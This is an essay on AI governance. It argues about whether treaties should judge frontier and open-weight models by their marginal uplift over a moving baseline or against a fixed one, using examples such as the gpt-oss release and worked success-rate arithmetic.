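Marginal uplift sounds like the fairest measure because it holds each developer responsible only for what its own model adds. The debate over open-weight models made the idea popular. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) assesses how much risk an open model adds to existing technology, given existing defences and new ones people are likely to build. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning, under which an open model that only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds very little risk.

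A halt tied to improvement over existing models can fail to trigger, because each released model becomes part of the baseline. Suppose a treaty allows a new model to raise novices' success rate by up to 10 points over the best existing model, and each release raises it by 6. No release breaks the rule, but after eight releases the success rate has risen from 20% to 68%. With a fixed baseline of 20%, the second release would have triggered the halt, because the total gain would have been 12 points.

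Developers could also exploit the rule. *Marginal Risk is BS*, another LessWrong post, points out that a company can always stay under a marginal limit by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, for example by splitting a 12-point improvement into two releases of 6 points each. The limit also applies to each developer separately. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though none of them has broken the rule.

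Before releasing gpt-oss, its first modern open-weight model, in 2025, OpenAI compared it with closed models and with open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave the difference from existing models more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little once the files were public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and about the same as its open rivals. The best models on the test were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. The release therefore added little to the knowledge already available from existing models, which was close to an expert's.

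The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that considering marginal risk helps keep rules proportionate, but warns that many small increases in risk could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. Better defences could slow this by reducing how much each increase helps an attacker. Raman and colleagues are stricter about open-weight models, which stay in the baseline permanently. They call judging each such model against the previous one a "slippery slope".

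Novices give a further reason to distrust the comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that a company can safely weaken its safeguards once a rival offers a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues observe that a regulator would be unlikely to accept a similar argument from an airline whose competitor had killed more passengers. The claim also assumes that attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions, and the doubts are probably strongest for novices, who tend to use whatever is famous and easy to install. A well-known chatbot that dropped its safeguards could help many novices, even if a more capable model without safeguards had been on Hugging Face for months.

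The industry defends moving baselines mainly on competitive grounds. The Frontier Model Forum says that a fixed historical standard is consistent and clear but could put developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That concern is much weaker under a treaty that binds all the leading developers.

A treaty that fixes the baseline must also choose its date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline from before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. For novice hacking, the condition may well be met already against a 2023 baseline, so the treaty would again have a trigger that fires on the day of signing. If the baseline includes the latest models, the condition may never be met.

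The negotiators could instead fix the baseline on the day they sign and count the total uplift from all later models. Suppose 40% of novices using the best tools available that day can break into a set of test networks, and the halt begins at 60%. If each later release added 6 points, the fourth would bring the rate to 64% and trigger the halt. The test networks would have to be hard enough to leave room for that increase, and Sperisen and colleagues think that challenges without active defenders are close to being too easy.

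Open-weight models remain available after release, which makes them dangerous but would also make them useful here. Developers retire closed models, and after a few years nobody outside the company can run them. With an open-weight model, testers could give new volunteers exactly the same model years later and compare their results with those of people using the newest one.

A baseline frozen at signing still rewards delay, as supporters of an immediate halt would point out. Every model that developers release during the talks becomes part of the baseline, so a government that wanted a weaker treaty could get one by negotiating slowly. The negotiators could prevent this by agreeing on the baseline date before anything else.
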